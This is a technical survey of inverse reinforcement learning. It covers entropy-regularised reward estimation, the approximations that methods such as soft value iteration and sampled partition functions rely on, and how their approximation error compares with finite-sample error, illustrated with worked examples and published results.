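# Approximations in inverse reinforcement learning and their finite-sample error

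## What inverse reinforcement learning estimates and where it approximates

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from records of an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL instead starts from behaviour, such as the driving logs that a car maker collects from its customers, and infers a reward that would explain it. The recorded states and actions are called demonstrations, and the agent that produced them is called the expert, even if it performs badly.

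*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching an optimal controller, and to economists of the 1970s who inferred utility functions from observed choices. The economists wanted the reward itself because copied behaviour stops being a reliable guide once the environment changes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert's turns has nothing to copy at an intersection the expert never visited, but a learned preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies there.

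*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy IRL as the most popular formulation. It looks for the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. This probability is easy to write down but impossible to compute exactly outside small problems, so practical methods replace it with a quantity they can compute.

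### The model of the agent

The setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward R(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ drawn from the transition law P(s′|s,a). A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent picks a in state s.

Entropy-regularised models add a bonus to the reward R equal to λ times the entropy of the agent's action choice, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where λ > 0 is the temperature. This bonus makes some randomness optimal. As Gleave and Toyer explain, it lets the model treat an expert's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, and every set of demonstrations has positive probability. Without the bonus, the agent would maximise expected discounted reward by always taking a best action, so a single recorded mistake would rule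 out every reward under which it was a mistake.

Write V(s) for the largest total of reward and entropy bonus that the agent can expect from state s onward, and Q(s,a) for what it can expect after committing to action a first. These satisfy

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

The second line is the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in having a log-sum-exp where the other has a maximum over actions. The policy that attains these values, the soft-optimal policy, is a softmax:

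π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

With two actions worth Q = 1 and Q = 0, a temperature λ of 1 gives the better action a probability of 73 per cent and V a value of 1.31. At a temperature of 0.1, the better action has a probability of 99.995 per cent, and V is within a hundred-thousandth of 1, the ordinary maximum. Only the ratio R/λ affects the policy, so doubling both R and λ leaves every choice probability unchanged. An estimator therefore cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the reward using demonstrations, and has to fix one of them in advance. Gleave and Toyer's formulas correspond to λ = 1.

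Now take N recorded transitions (s₁,a₁), …, (s_N,a_N). The natural estimator maximises the average log-likelihood

L(R) = (1/N) Σᵢ log π_R(aᵢ|sᵢ) = (1/λN) Σᵢ [Q_R(sᵢ,aᵢ) − V_R(sᵢ)]

where the subscript marks quantities that belong to the candidate reward R. The probabilities of the state transitions enter the full likelihood too, but they do not depend on R and drop out of the maximisation. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimator in this form and subtract a penalty on R, which can favour smooth or sparse rewards or settle ties between rewards that fit equally well.

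Most of the computation in evaluating L(R) goes into finding Q_R and V_R, which requires solving a new control problem for each candidate reward R. For a reward with parameters θ, Gleave and Toyer derive the gradient as the expected sum of the reward's derivatives along the expert's trajectories, minus the same expectation along trajectories of the soft-optimal policy for the current θ. Averaging over the recorded data gives an estimate of the first expectation. The second requires the soft-optimal policy, so every step of gradient ascent involves solving the control problem again.

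### One state's actions and whole trajectories

The softmax policy contains a sum over the actions available in one state. With five actions, the sum has five terms and is quick to compute once Q is known. (Continuous actions turn the sum into an integral, though only over the dimensions of a single action.) The partition function Z has far more terms. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced it as part of a single distribution over complete decision sequences. In a deterministic environment, a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) has probability exp(R(τ)/λ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)/λ) over every feasible trajectory. With five actions and fifty steps, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ trajectories.

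There is a link between the two. Consider a task of T steps with no discounting and a fixed starting state s₀, where V now also depends on the number of steps left. The softmax policy gives λ log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + E[V(s′)|s,a] − V(s). Summed along a trajectory, most of the values cancel:

λ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = R(τ) − V(s₀) − Σₜ ( V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ] )

The last sum measures how much better the random transitions turned out than the agent could expect. In a deterministic environment it is zero, which leaves the 2008 formula with Z = exp(V(s₀)/λ). One backward pass through the soft Bellman equation therefore sums over all 9 × 10³⁴ trajectories, in time proportional to states times actions times steps. This works when there are few enough states to list and the transition law is known. Neither condition holds for a robot arm controlled from camera images, so the backward pass can't be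 used there. Gleave and Toyer note that computing Z is equivalent to solving an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem to optimality.

The same decomposition explains how maximum entropy IRL relates to maximum causal entropy IRL. Among the trajectory distributions that match the expert's average features (the quantities that a linear reward weights), maximum entropy IRL selects the one with the largest entropy over entire trajectories. That entropy combines the randomness of the agent's choices with the randomness of the environment's transitions. Deterministic transitions add no entropy, so maximising the total is the same as maximising the agent's part. If transitions are random, however, the method favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaces the objective with causal entropy,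 which conditions each action only on what the agent has seen by that point. The soft Bellman equation follows from this choice.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the difference with a small example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a sure two-step path, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. On average the shortcut is worth −49.5. If the 2008 formula is extended to stochastic environments by multiplying in the transition probabilities, a successful shortcut's log weight falls by only log 2, however bad the outcome of a failed one. At a temperature of 1 and a small enough discount factor (below about 0.31, if the reward arrives on entering a state), the formula gives the successful shortcut more weight than the safe path. This distorts the estimated reward as well as the predicted behavior. If the experts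 always avoid the shortcut, the estimator cannot explain their choice by the −100, because lowering that number only removes failed shortcuts from the sum. It has to raise the reward of the intermediate state on the safe path instead. In October 2026, Gammelli and colleagues still give the extended formula as the version for stochastic environments.

Even under the causal version, luck affects finite data because its average over n recorded trajectories is generally not zero, although its expectation is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares maximum likelihood with min-max IRL, which chooses the reward under which the expert falls least short of the soft-optimal agent. The two estimators are equivalent with unlimited data, and with any amount of data when the dynamics are deterministic. With random transitions and finite n, their objectives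 differ by the averaged luck term, and only the min-max objective is guaranteed to stay convex. The gradient described above, demonstrated minus expected, is strictly the gradient of the min-max objective. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge that their derivation drops an expectation, a step that is not exact for a finite dataset but that they consider reasonable when the dataset is large.

### Many rewards for one policy

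Suppose the data were unlimited, so that the expert's policy π held no more secrets. The reward would still be undetermined. Rearranging the softmax policy gives R(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γ E[V(s′)|s,a], and π carries no information about V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function f of the state can take V's place:

R_f(s,a) = f(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γ E[f(s′) | s,a]

Each R_f has π as its soft-optimal policy, and no other reward does, so the functions R_f are the compatible rewards. To see that π is soft-optimal for R_f, we can use f as a trial value function. Then Q(s,a) = f(s) + λ log π(a|s), and because the probabilities in a state add to one, the log-sum-exp over actions returns f(s), as the soft Bellman equation requires. Cao and colleagues also count one degree of freedom per state, because a reward has one number per state and action, and the policy fixes all but one of them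 in each state.

That freedom can be large. For example, an agent might move between two rooms, A and B, tossing a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or cross, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. With f = 0 in both rooms, every action has a reward of −0.69. With f(A) = 0 and f(B) = 10, the rewards are −0.69 for staying in A, −9.69 for crossing to B, 0.31 for staying in B and 9.31 for crossing back. Both sets of rewards fit this agent perfectly, but they predict different behaviour for an agent with γ = 0, which ignores the future. That agent still tosses a fair coin under the first set, but under the second it stays when in A and crosses when in B about 99.99 per cent of the time.

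The error of the estimated reward is undefined until we choose one compatible reward as the target. The condition that selects this target is called a normalisation. In the two-room example, requiring zero reward for staying makes all four rewards zero, while requiring f = 0 makes them all −0.69. Belomestny and colleagues choose a least-squares representative. Errors computed under different normalisations are not comparable, and a penalty added to help the optimiser can act as an unintended normalisation.

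One can also estimate the whole set of feasible rewards instead of choosing one. For two-player games, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) bounds the distance between this set and its estimate, so that each member of either set has a near neighbour in the other. Alternatively, more informative data can narrow the set. Cao and colleagues show that if two agents share a reward but differ in discount factor, or face sufficiently different transition laws, their two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Recovering the reward involves solving a linear system, which they warn must be well conditioned. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

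### What each approximation replaces

Soft value iteration approximates the Q_R and V_R in the log-likelihood. It starts from a guess and applies the soft Bellman update to every state K times, and the resulting values are used in place of the exact ones. When γ is below 1, the values converge to the unique solution as K grows, so the error comes from stopping early.

In problems with continuous states and actions, the integral that normalises the likelihood can be approximated with a local linear-quadratic model, which treats the dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic near a demonstrated trajectory. The exponential of the reward then has the shape of a Gaussian, so its integral has a closed form. This Laplace approximation assumes that the demonstrated trajectory is at least locally optimal and that other high-reward trajectories lie close to it.

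Z equals the expectation of exp(R(τ)/λ)/q(τ) under any distribution q that can be sampled, has a density that can be evaluated, and gives some probability to every feasible trajectory. Sampling methods keep Z and estimate it by averaging this ratio over a finite number of trajectories drawn from q. Gleave and Toyer describe how guided cost learning, a method for continuous control, uses the same ratios as weights to estimate the second expectation in the gradient, which would otherwise require a full solution for the current reward.

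The fourth approximation replaces log π_R, the term summed in the likelihood, with the logarithm of a density ratio. This ratio is the probability of a transition under the expert divided by its probability under a reference process, such as the system's passive dynamics. In the soft-optimal model, the log ratio is linear in the reward and in the change in value from one state to the next. A classifier trained to distinguish expert transitions from reference transitions can estimate the log ratio without first solving the soft Bellman equation or computing Z.

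These substitutions can reduce accuracy in practice. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents an exact algorithm for the 2008 model and reports that it learned rewards better than approximate algorithms did. This comparison is possible only on problems where the exact answer can be computed.

### Sampling error and approximation error

Three rewards are in play once someone runs such a method: the normalised target, the reward that would exactly maximise the likelihood on the data at hand, and the reward that the computer returns. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the last to the first is at most

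(returned reward to exact maximiser) + (exact maximiser to target)

The first distance is approximation error, which comes from replacing an exact quantity with a computable one. More demonstrations alone do not remove it. The second is sampling error, which comes from having finitely many demonstrations and shrinks as more are added.

Sampling error can be severe because the reward depends on the logarithm of the policy. If the expert chooses an action on one in a hundred visits to a state, there is a 37 per cent chance that a hundred recorded visits will not include it. Its observed frequency is then zero, so a naive reconstruction takes the logarithm of zero and assigns the action a reward of minus infinity. This is a failure of coverage, the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the estimate depends on.

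Some errors are harder to assign to one of the two kinds. Noise in a sampled estimate of Z counts as approximation error because it comes from the sampler's draws, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. A classifier learns from the demonstrations, so part of its error shrinks as N grows, but the part that comes from using too simple a family of classifiers remains. If no reward in the chosen family makes the expert soft-optimal, the problem is misspecified. The target is then only the best available fit, and neither more data nor more computation closes the remaining gap.

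Theorems about these errors also come in two kinds, with confusingly similar names. Under a finite-sample bound, the error from n demonstrated trajectories is below some ε with a stated probability. Under a finite-time guarantee, the algorithm comes within ε of the best attainable value of its objective, or of a point where the gradient vanishes, after a stated number of optimisation steps on the data it has. Neither implies the other. With only twenty demonstrations, the likelihood may be almost flat, so an algorithm can converge quickly to its maximum and still have a large estimation error. Conversely, a finite-sample bound may apply to a maximiser that no known algorithm finds efficiently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour raise this possibility for maximum likelihood, writing that it is unclear whether the problem is computationally tractable under stochastic dynamics.

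### A claim about finite samples, and its revision

In the first version of their paper, dated 7 December 2025, Belomestny and colleagues ended their literature survey by claiming that the field relies on these four heuristics, "whose statistical behavior under finite samples is not yet well understood". If they are right, a practitioner who fits a reward with any of the four has little theory for predicting how far the estimate will improve with more data.

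The revised version drops the sentence and states a narrower gap. It says that identifiability results mainly characterise the whole set of compatible rewards, and that existing statistical guarantees typically do not cover one specific two-step procedure. This procedure first estimates the expert's policy from a dependent chain of transitions, then reconstructs a least-squares reward from the soft Bellman equation. The paper's own theorems are about this procedure.

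The narrower wording is easier to defend. "Not yet well understood" was too sweeping for IRL as a whole, since the revised survey lists a substantial body of statistical work on learning compatible rewards: sample-efficient methods for a learner who can query a simulator, minimax lower bounds for that line of algorithms, and offline results that assume good coverage. The phrase may still be true of the four approximations. The survey presents those results as answers to how much data it takes to learn a set of rewards, not how much error a truncated sweep or a sampled Z adds, and deleting the sentence doesn't mean that bounds on that error exist. In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly called entropy regularisation in IRL "poorly understood from a statistical perspective" before proving bounds of their own. Their bounds are stated in terms of the number of trajectories and apply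 to the exact minimiser of the min-max objective, so they don't include the error from approximating that minimiser.

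## Solving the soft Bellman equation by repeated sweeps

With a short enough list of states and a known transition law, one can fit a reward by solving the control problem afresh for every candidate. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out the whole loop for a reward that a neural network computes from features of each state. With λ = 1, which the formulas below also assume, one pass goes like this:

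1. Run the network on every state's features. Its outputs are the current guess of the reward.
2. Run soft value iteration until no state's value changes by more than a tolerance, and compute the soft-optimal policy from the result.
3. Compute the expected visits. Put probability one on the start state, push it forward through the policy and the transition law, and add up what each state receives over all steps.
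4. Subtract the expected visits from the demonstrated visits. The difference is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each state's reward.
5. Pass that difference back through the network and adjust the weights.

A state that the expert visits more often than the model does gets a higher reward on the next pass. If the network is a single linear layer, the loop reduces to the 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues.

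The test problems in the 2015 paper were small. One of them, Objectworld, has 1,024 cells and a reward that depends on the distances to coloured objects. The inner solve takes little compute at that size, and the methods performed differently because they could represent different families of rewards. A linear reward did badly. The network needed more demonstrations than a Gaussian process to reach the same accuracy on Objectworld, but it did better on a second problem where the reward depended on how many of nine neighbouring cells were blue.

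Economists had the same double loop much earlier. John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, from a 1987 study of when a bus depot replaced its engines, searches over reward parameters in an outer loop and solves a Bellman equation in an inner one. Rust's agent maximises exactly instead of randomising, but it sees a random shock to each option's payoff that the researcher does not see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax, and the value recursion is the soft Bellman equation up to a constant. Economists called this line of work structural estimation, which *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) lists among the earlier names for IRL.

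### Stopping after K sweeps

When γ is below 1, each sweep shrinks the largest error in V by at least the factor γ, so after K sweeps

max |V_K − V| ≤ γ^K max |V₀ − V|

At γ = 0.99, this guarantees that the error at least halves every 69 sweeps. If the sweeps stop once no value changes by more than ε, the remaining error can still be as large as γε/(1−γ), which is 99ε at the same discount factor.

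A small example shows how stopping the sweeps early affects the estimated reward. An agent chooses once between two options. The first leads to a state that gives a reward of θ at every step forever, and the second leads to a state that gives no reward. The first option has value γθ/(1−γ) and the second has value zero, so the log-odds of choosing the first are γθ/(1−γ). If the analyst starts from V = 0 and stops after K sweeps, the computed value of the rewarding state is θ(1−γ^K)/(1−γ), because the sum includes only K rewards. Matching the observed log-odds then makes the fitted θ too large by a factor of 1/(1−γ^K).

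Take γ = 0.99 and a true θ of 0.01, so that the agent picks the paying state 73 per cent of the time.

| Sweeps K | Inflation of θ | Fitted θ | Predicted choice of the paying state when someone solves the fitted reward exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.53 | 0.0253 | 92% |
| 100 | 1.58 | 0.0158 | 83% |
| 270 | 1.07 | 0.0107 | 74% |
| 500 | 1.007 | 0.0101 | 73% |

With 1,000 observed choices, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.071, about 7 per cent of their true value of 0.99, so the sampling error in θ is also about 7 per cent. The truncation error is eight times as large at K = 100, equal to the sampling error near K = 270, and hardly matters at K = 500. With 100,000 choices, however, the sampling error falls to 0.7 per cent, which is about the same as the truncation error at K = 500, so truncation matters again. Each hundredfold increase in data reduces the sampling error tenfold,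 and it takes about 230 more sweeps to shrink the truncation error by the same factor.

The usual diagnostics do not detect this error. The truncated model fits the choices perfectly at every K because the inflated θ and the missing payments cancel, so the held-out likelihood is the same for K = 50 as for K = 5,000. The standard error does not reflect the error either. At K = 50, a conventional 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.022 to 0.029 and excludes the true value by a wide margin. The error becomes visible only when someone uses the reward with a better solver, as in the last column, or in another environment.

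The inflation also distorts the relative sizes of the rewards, so it is not a harmless change of scale. The first sweep counts immediate rewards in full, so a fit with too few sweeps still estimates them correctly. It overestimates delayed rewards, which makes the expert look more interested in distant goals than it is.

### From a value error to a wrong gradient

In the same example, the demonstrated and expected visits should agree at the true θ, so the gradient should be zero. With K = 50, however, the model underestimates the value of the rewarded state and picks it only 60 per cent of the time, 13 percentage points less than the expert does. The gradient is therefore nonzero, and the updates raise θ above its true value until the visits match.

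In general the error passes through two stages. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, show that if Q is wrong by at most e in every state and action, the logarithm of each action probability is wrong by at most 2e. The wrong policy then produces wrong expected visits. If the derivative of the reward with respect to its parameters has size at most L, a short calculation bounds the resulting error in the gradient by

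L e / (1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a wrong action changes every later state, and the other because the agent can take a wrong action at every step. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 10,000 in the worst case, so a tolerance that looks strict for values can be loose for rewards. The example above has only one of the two factors because it involves a single choice.

By contrast, *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which a single sweep per reward update led to a lower loss than a full inner solve. The experiment ran maximum entropy IRL on Objectworld with 1.7 million transitions and measured how much value, under the true reward, an agent loses by following the learned reward. The loss was 11.58 with the full solve and 4.33 with the single sweep. The single sweep took longer, 12.2 hours against 8.08, because it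 needed many more reward updates. With an expert that always took the best action, the losses were almost the same, at 2.8 for the full solve and 2.96 for the single sweep.

A linear reward cannot represent the true reward in Objectworld, so both runs could only approximate it. The extra error from truncation can move such an approximation closer to the true reward or further from it, so this result is not a reason to truncate. Kalweit and colleagues' method avoids the inner loop by working from the expert's action probabilities. When given the exact probabilities, it reached a loss of 0.09 in under two minutes.

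### Sweeps on a road network

The γ^K bound does not help in a route-finding problem without discounting, where the number of sweeps needed depends on distance. The usual starting value is zero at the destination and minus infinity everywhere else, and each sweep carries information one road segment further out. A driver who starts 400 segments away has no feasible route under the model until the 400th sweep. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives the minimum K for arbitrary destinations as the diameter of the graph, the largest number of segments separating any two points. The road network in that paper has 200 million states.

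The Google Maps team shortened the computation with a better starting value. They started from the reward of the best route from each state to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can compute. That reward can't exceed the log-sum-exp over all routes, so it lies between the usual starting value and the solution, and the sweeps only have to add the contribution of the other routes.

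The team also made the number of sweeps adjustable, as a horizon H. Their method uses the soft policy for H steps and then follows the single best route. It becomes the older maximum margin planning method with H = 0, Bayesian IRL with H = 1 and maximum entropy IRL with unlimited H. On a test set of metropolitan areas, with the same type of reward model throughout, the share of car routes that the methods predicted exactly was 46.8 per cent for H = 0, 49.9 per cent for H = 1 and 50.1 per cent for unlimited H. The receding-horizon version reached 50.3 per cent, so one soft step gave most of the improvement. But this score measures only route prediction, and the two-option example shows that a model can predict choices perfectly with a badly inflated reward.

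### The grid, the transition model and the fitted value

More sweeps remove the truncation error, but not the error from the other three choices inside the loop. If each sweep's update is wrong by up to ε, the values settle to within ε/(1−γ) of the exact solution.

The simplest way to sweep over a continuous state, such as the position of a car, is to divide it into a grid of cells and treat every point in a cell alike. This averages the reward within each cell, which blurs a narrow obstacle or a kerb. It also changes the motion between cells. If the car moves less than half a cell per step and the model rounds to the nearest cell, the modelled car never leaves its cell, and the reward has to be fitted to account for the real car's movement. A finer grid fixes both problems, but 100 cells per dimension make a million states in three dimensions and a trillion in six.

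The Google Maps team reduced the number of states by merging each road segment that has only one way out into the segment after it and adding up their features. This is exact when the reward is linear in the features, because the sum of the two segments' rewards then equals the reward of their summed features, but it is an approximation when the reward is a neural network.

The transition model matters even more. Suppose the analyst has to estimate the chance of staying in the earlier state, where the agent stays for ever and receives θ at every step. The agent stayed on all 98 visits in the data. A common smoothing rule adds one imaginary observation of each outcome, staying and leaving, which gives an estimate of 99/100. With γ = 0.99, the computed value of the state falls from 100θ to θ/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50θ, so the fitted θ doubles. This one per cent error in a single transition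 probability distorts θ as much as stopping after some 70 sweeps.

Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, presented in 2023, derived the general form of this error. They let the model agent plan with an estimated transition law P̂ while the expert's data come from the true law P. The log-likelihood then equals an expression one can compute, the expert's total reward minus the model's value at the start, plus

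γ/(1−γ) × the expert's average of Σ V(s′) ( P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) )

This is the telescoping sum that links the softmax policy to whole trajectories, except that one of its terms uses the estimated law instead of the true one. The average is over the states and actions that the expert visits, so the estimated law only has to be accurate there for this term.

The last choice is to approximate V or Q with a function, usually a neural network, because there are too many states to store a number for each. Each sweep then becomes a regression on sampled transitions. Fitted Q-evaluation, which the two-step estimators use, does this for a fixed policy. The function may be unable to represent the exact update, and there may be few samples from the states the policy tends to visit. Both errors recur at every sweep and accumulate by the same factor of 1/(1−γ).

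### Visit probabilities in the 2008 algorithm

Many published results, even on small problems with a known transition law, rest on an approximation that went unnoticed for years. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Aaron Snoswell, Surya Singh and Nan Ye found that the procedure Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 and updated in 2010 computes the expected visits only approximately. Ziebart confirmed this to them. They also found that most online implementations had copied the procedure.

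The cause is in the forward pass. The algorithm converts the trajectory weights of the 2008 model into action probabilities for each state, then propagates the start distribution forward using those probabilities and the ordinary transition law. When transitions are random, this is inconsistent with the trajectory model, in which the reward also changes how likely each random outcome is.

Snoswell and colleagues prove this with an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. The 2008 algorithm returns equal visits to all states whatever the reward, but in the trajectory model the visits are proportional to exp(R(s)). If there are two states, with rewards of 1 and 0, the better one gets 73 per cent of visits in the trajectory model and 50 per cent from the algorithm.

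Their exact algorithm borrows the forward-backward method from sequence models. For state rewards, no discounting and paths of T states, it amounts to

α₁(s) = p₀(s) exp(R(s)),  αₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ αₜ(s) P(s′|s,a) exp(R(s′))

β_T(s) = 1,  βₜ(s) = Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(R(s′)) βₜ₊₁(s′)

probability of being in s at step t = αₜ(s) βₜ(s) / Z

where p₀ is the distribution of the first state, the first sum runs over s and a, and the second over a and s′. The forward quantity α adds up the weight of every path that reaches s at step t, and the backward quantity β adds up the weight of every way to continue. Z is the sum of α_T over all states. Demonstrations of different lengths would make the running time quadratic in the longest one. The authors avoid this by padding short paths with a dummy state that pays nothing, which made the computation about 10 times faster on a 16-state problem and 100 times faster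 on a larger version.

The experiment compared the three algorithms on FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid on which the agent slips at random. It was repeated 50 times, each time with 50 demonstrations from an optimal policy. The error is the total value, summed over all states, that an agent loses under the true reward by optimising the learned one.

| Algorithm | Value lost (mean and 90% interval) | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
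|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 |
| 2008 version | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 |
| 2010 version | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 |

The interval for the 2008 version has zero width because fifty different datasets led to policies of the same poor value. The demonstrations therefore had practically no influence on the result.

The "exact" algorithm is exact for the 2008 trajectory model, which is itself doubtful when transitions are random. In the proof's environment, an agent can't influence where it goes and would spend half its time in each of the two states. The supposedly wrong algorithm and the soft Bellman equation both predict this. The FrozenLake results hint at the same problem. As the number of demonstrations grew, the exact algorithm's error levelled off above zero. The optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82 per cent of episodes, and deleting the failed episodes from the data brought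 the error down to zero. This suggests that the algorithm is probably treating the expert's bad luck as a preference.

The exact algorithm also did better than the 2008 version where transitions are deterministic, so the inconsistency over random outcomes can't explain the gap there. Snoswell and colleagues matched GPS records from taxis in Porto to a network of 292,604 road segments, kept 19,359 trips, and trained on 70 per cent of them. On the rest, the exact algorithm predicted routes better than the 2008 version and better than a rule that always takes the shortest path. The 2008 version did far worse than the shortest-path rule and about as badly as a model with random weights. This may be because the 2008 procedure reuses one set of action probabilities at every step, whereas the exact one accounts for how many steps remain.

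### Updating the reward before the values have converged

Solving the inner problem fully at each update is wasteful because the reward changes only slightly between updates, so the old values are nearly right for the new reward. Starting each solve from the previous values also removes the bias in the two-option example, because successive updates add in the missing rewards.

Zeng and colleagues' 2022 method takes this to its limit. Each iteration evaluates the current policy, improves it once by setting it proportional to exp(Q), draws one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy, and moves the reward parameters by the difference between their reward gradients. The policy always lags behind the reward. If eₖ is the error of Q at iteration k, the proof shows that

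eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + 2 L_q ‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖

where L_q measures how strongly Q responds to the reward parameters. Old errors fade by the factor γ, and each reward step adds a new one in proportion to its length. With short enough steps the policy keeps up.

The theorem shows that after M iterations with step sizes proportional to M^(−1/2), the average policy error and the average squared gradient are both of order M^(−1/2), so halving them takes four times as many iterations. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the likelihood is concave and the method approaches the likelihood's global maximum. Otherwise it approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. The theorem does not establish how many demonstrations are needed for that maximum to lie near the true reward. It also assumes that each policy is evaluated exactly, whereas the paper's robot experiments use a few steps of a standard deep reinforcement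 learning method instead.

Their offline version from 2023 learns the transition law from a fixed dataset and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the learned law is uncertain. It has guarantees for both the number of iterations and the number of transitions in the dataset. The iteration bound is again of order M^(−1/2), plus a term for the error in the fitted Q that more iterations do not remove. For finite state spaces, the number of transitions needed to guarantee a log-likelihood within ε of the best attainable grows with the number of state-action pairs the expert visits, times the number of states it visits, divided by (1−γ)²ε². Neither bound accounts for having finitely many demonstrations, because the proof assumes the expert's own average is known exactly.

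Even a reward that attains the best possible likelihood can be wrong, because the likelihood is computed for an agent that plans with the learned transition law and the penalty. Suppose the expert avoids a bridge because it often collapses, and the transition data never include the bridge. The learned law doesn't include the collapses, so the fitted reward may have to give bridges a low reward to explain the expert's behavior. Covering the expert's own states is therefore enough for the likelihood guarantee, but not for recovering the correct reward.

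The experiments show how much the transition data matter. With the same 5,000 expert demonstrations of a simulated running robot, the method scored 7,641 when it learned the transition law from medium-quality data and 11,231 when the data also contained expert behaviour. The expert scored 12,175.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, dropped the assumption of exact policy evaluation. They represent both the reward and Q with two-layer neural networks and update Q with one sampled step per iteration. The guaranteed convergence is much slower as a result. The errors shrink like M^(−1/8), where M is the number of iterations, so halving them takes 256 times as many iterations. A further error term disappears only as the networks become infinitely wide. In that limit the objective is nearly concave in the reward parameters,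 so they claim a global optimum.

The paper also has a corollary on how many demonstrations are needed. For a network of width m, it requires at least 2 ln(2/δ) / (ε²m²(1−γ)²) trajectories to bring the likelihood within ε of its best value with probability 1 − δ. With m = 10,000, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is less than a tenth of one trajectory, which cannot be right. The proof sketch applies Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on the average of independent draws, to the fitted parameter. But the inequality holds for a parameter chosen before seeing the data, and the fitted parameter depends on the data. Repairing the proof would require a bound that holds for all parameters at once, and such bounds usually grow with the size of the network. Until the proof is repaired, only the paper's guarantee about iterations is usable.

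Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, get rid of the inner problem altogether. They search over Q instead of over the reward. Any function Q is the exact solution for some reward, namely

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ log Σ_b exp(Q(s′,b)) | s,a ]

so there is nothing to solve, and the softmax of Q gives the policy at once. The authors prove that the resulting objective is concave in Q and has a single maximum, which is also the solution of the original problem. The proof covers finite states and actions and takes all expectations as known. It is a statement about the objective and guarantees neither a number of iterations nor a number of demonstrations.

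The approximation error moves to the step that computes the reward from Q. That step subtracts one large number from another to get a small one. In the two-option example, the rewarded state has a value of 1 and a reward of 0.01, so a one per cent error in Q at that state is as large as the reward, even if the next state's value is correct. The step also requires the average value over possible next states. IQ-Learn's objective applies a concave function to the reward, so using a single recorded next state instead of the average biases the objective downward wherever transitions are random.

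The evidence on IQ-Learn's rewards is mixed. Garg and colleagues report a high positive correlation with the true rewards on standard benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues used rewards learned on one simulated four-legged robot to train a partly disabled one. The disabled robot scored −1.04 with IQ-Learn's reward, 187.69 with the reward from their own method, and 320.15 with the true reward. Both results can hold because compatible rewards differ by a term that depends on the transition law, so a reward that is right for the first robot may be wrong for the second. The comparison was also uneven. Zeng and colleagues restricted their own reward to depend only on the state, which removes much of the freedom to differ in this way. They also ran IQ-Learn themselves and found its training unstable.

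### Doubling K or the grid

The clearest sign that K is too small is an estimate that changes when K is doubled. Both fits use the same demonstrations, so sampling error cannot explain the change, but the temperature, the normalisation, any penalty and the starting value must also stay the same. In the two-option example, the fitted θ goes from 0.0253 at 50 sweeps to 0.0158 at 100, 0.0115 at 200 and 0.0102 at 400. The estimate at K = 100 is still 58 per cent too high, even after the large correction from K = 50, so one should keep doubling until the change is small compared with the standard error.

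The same test works for a grid if one halves the cell width. When each halving changes the estimate by about half as much as the one before, the remaining error is roughly as large as the last change. Single-loop methods have no K to double, but one can freeze the final reward, run the inner solve for much longer, and check whether the expected visits still match the demonstrated ones.

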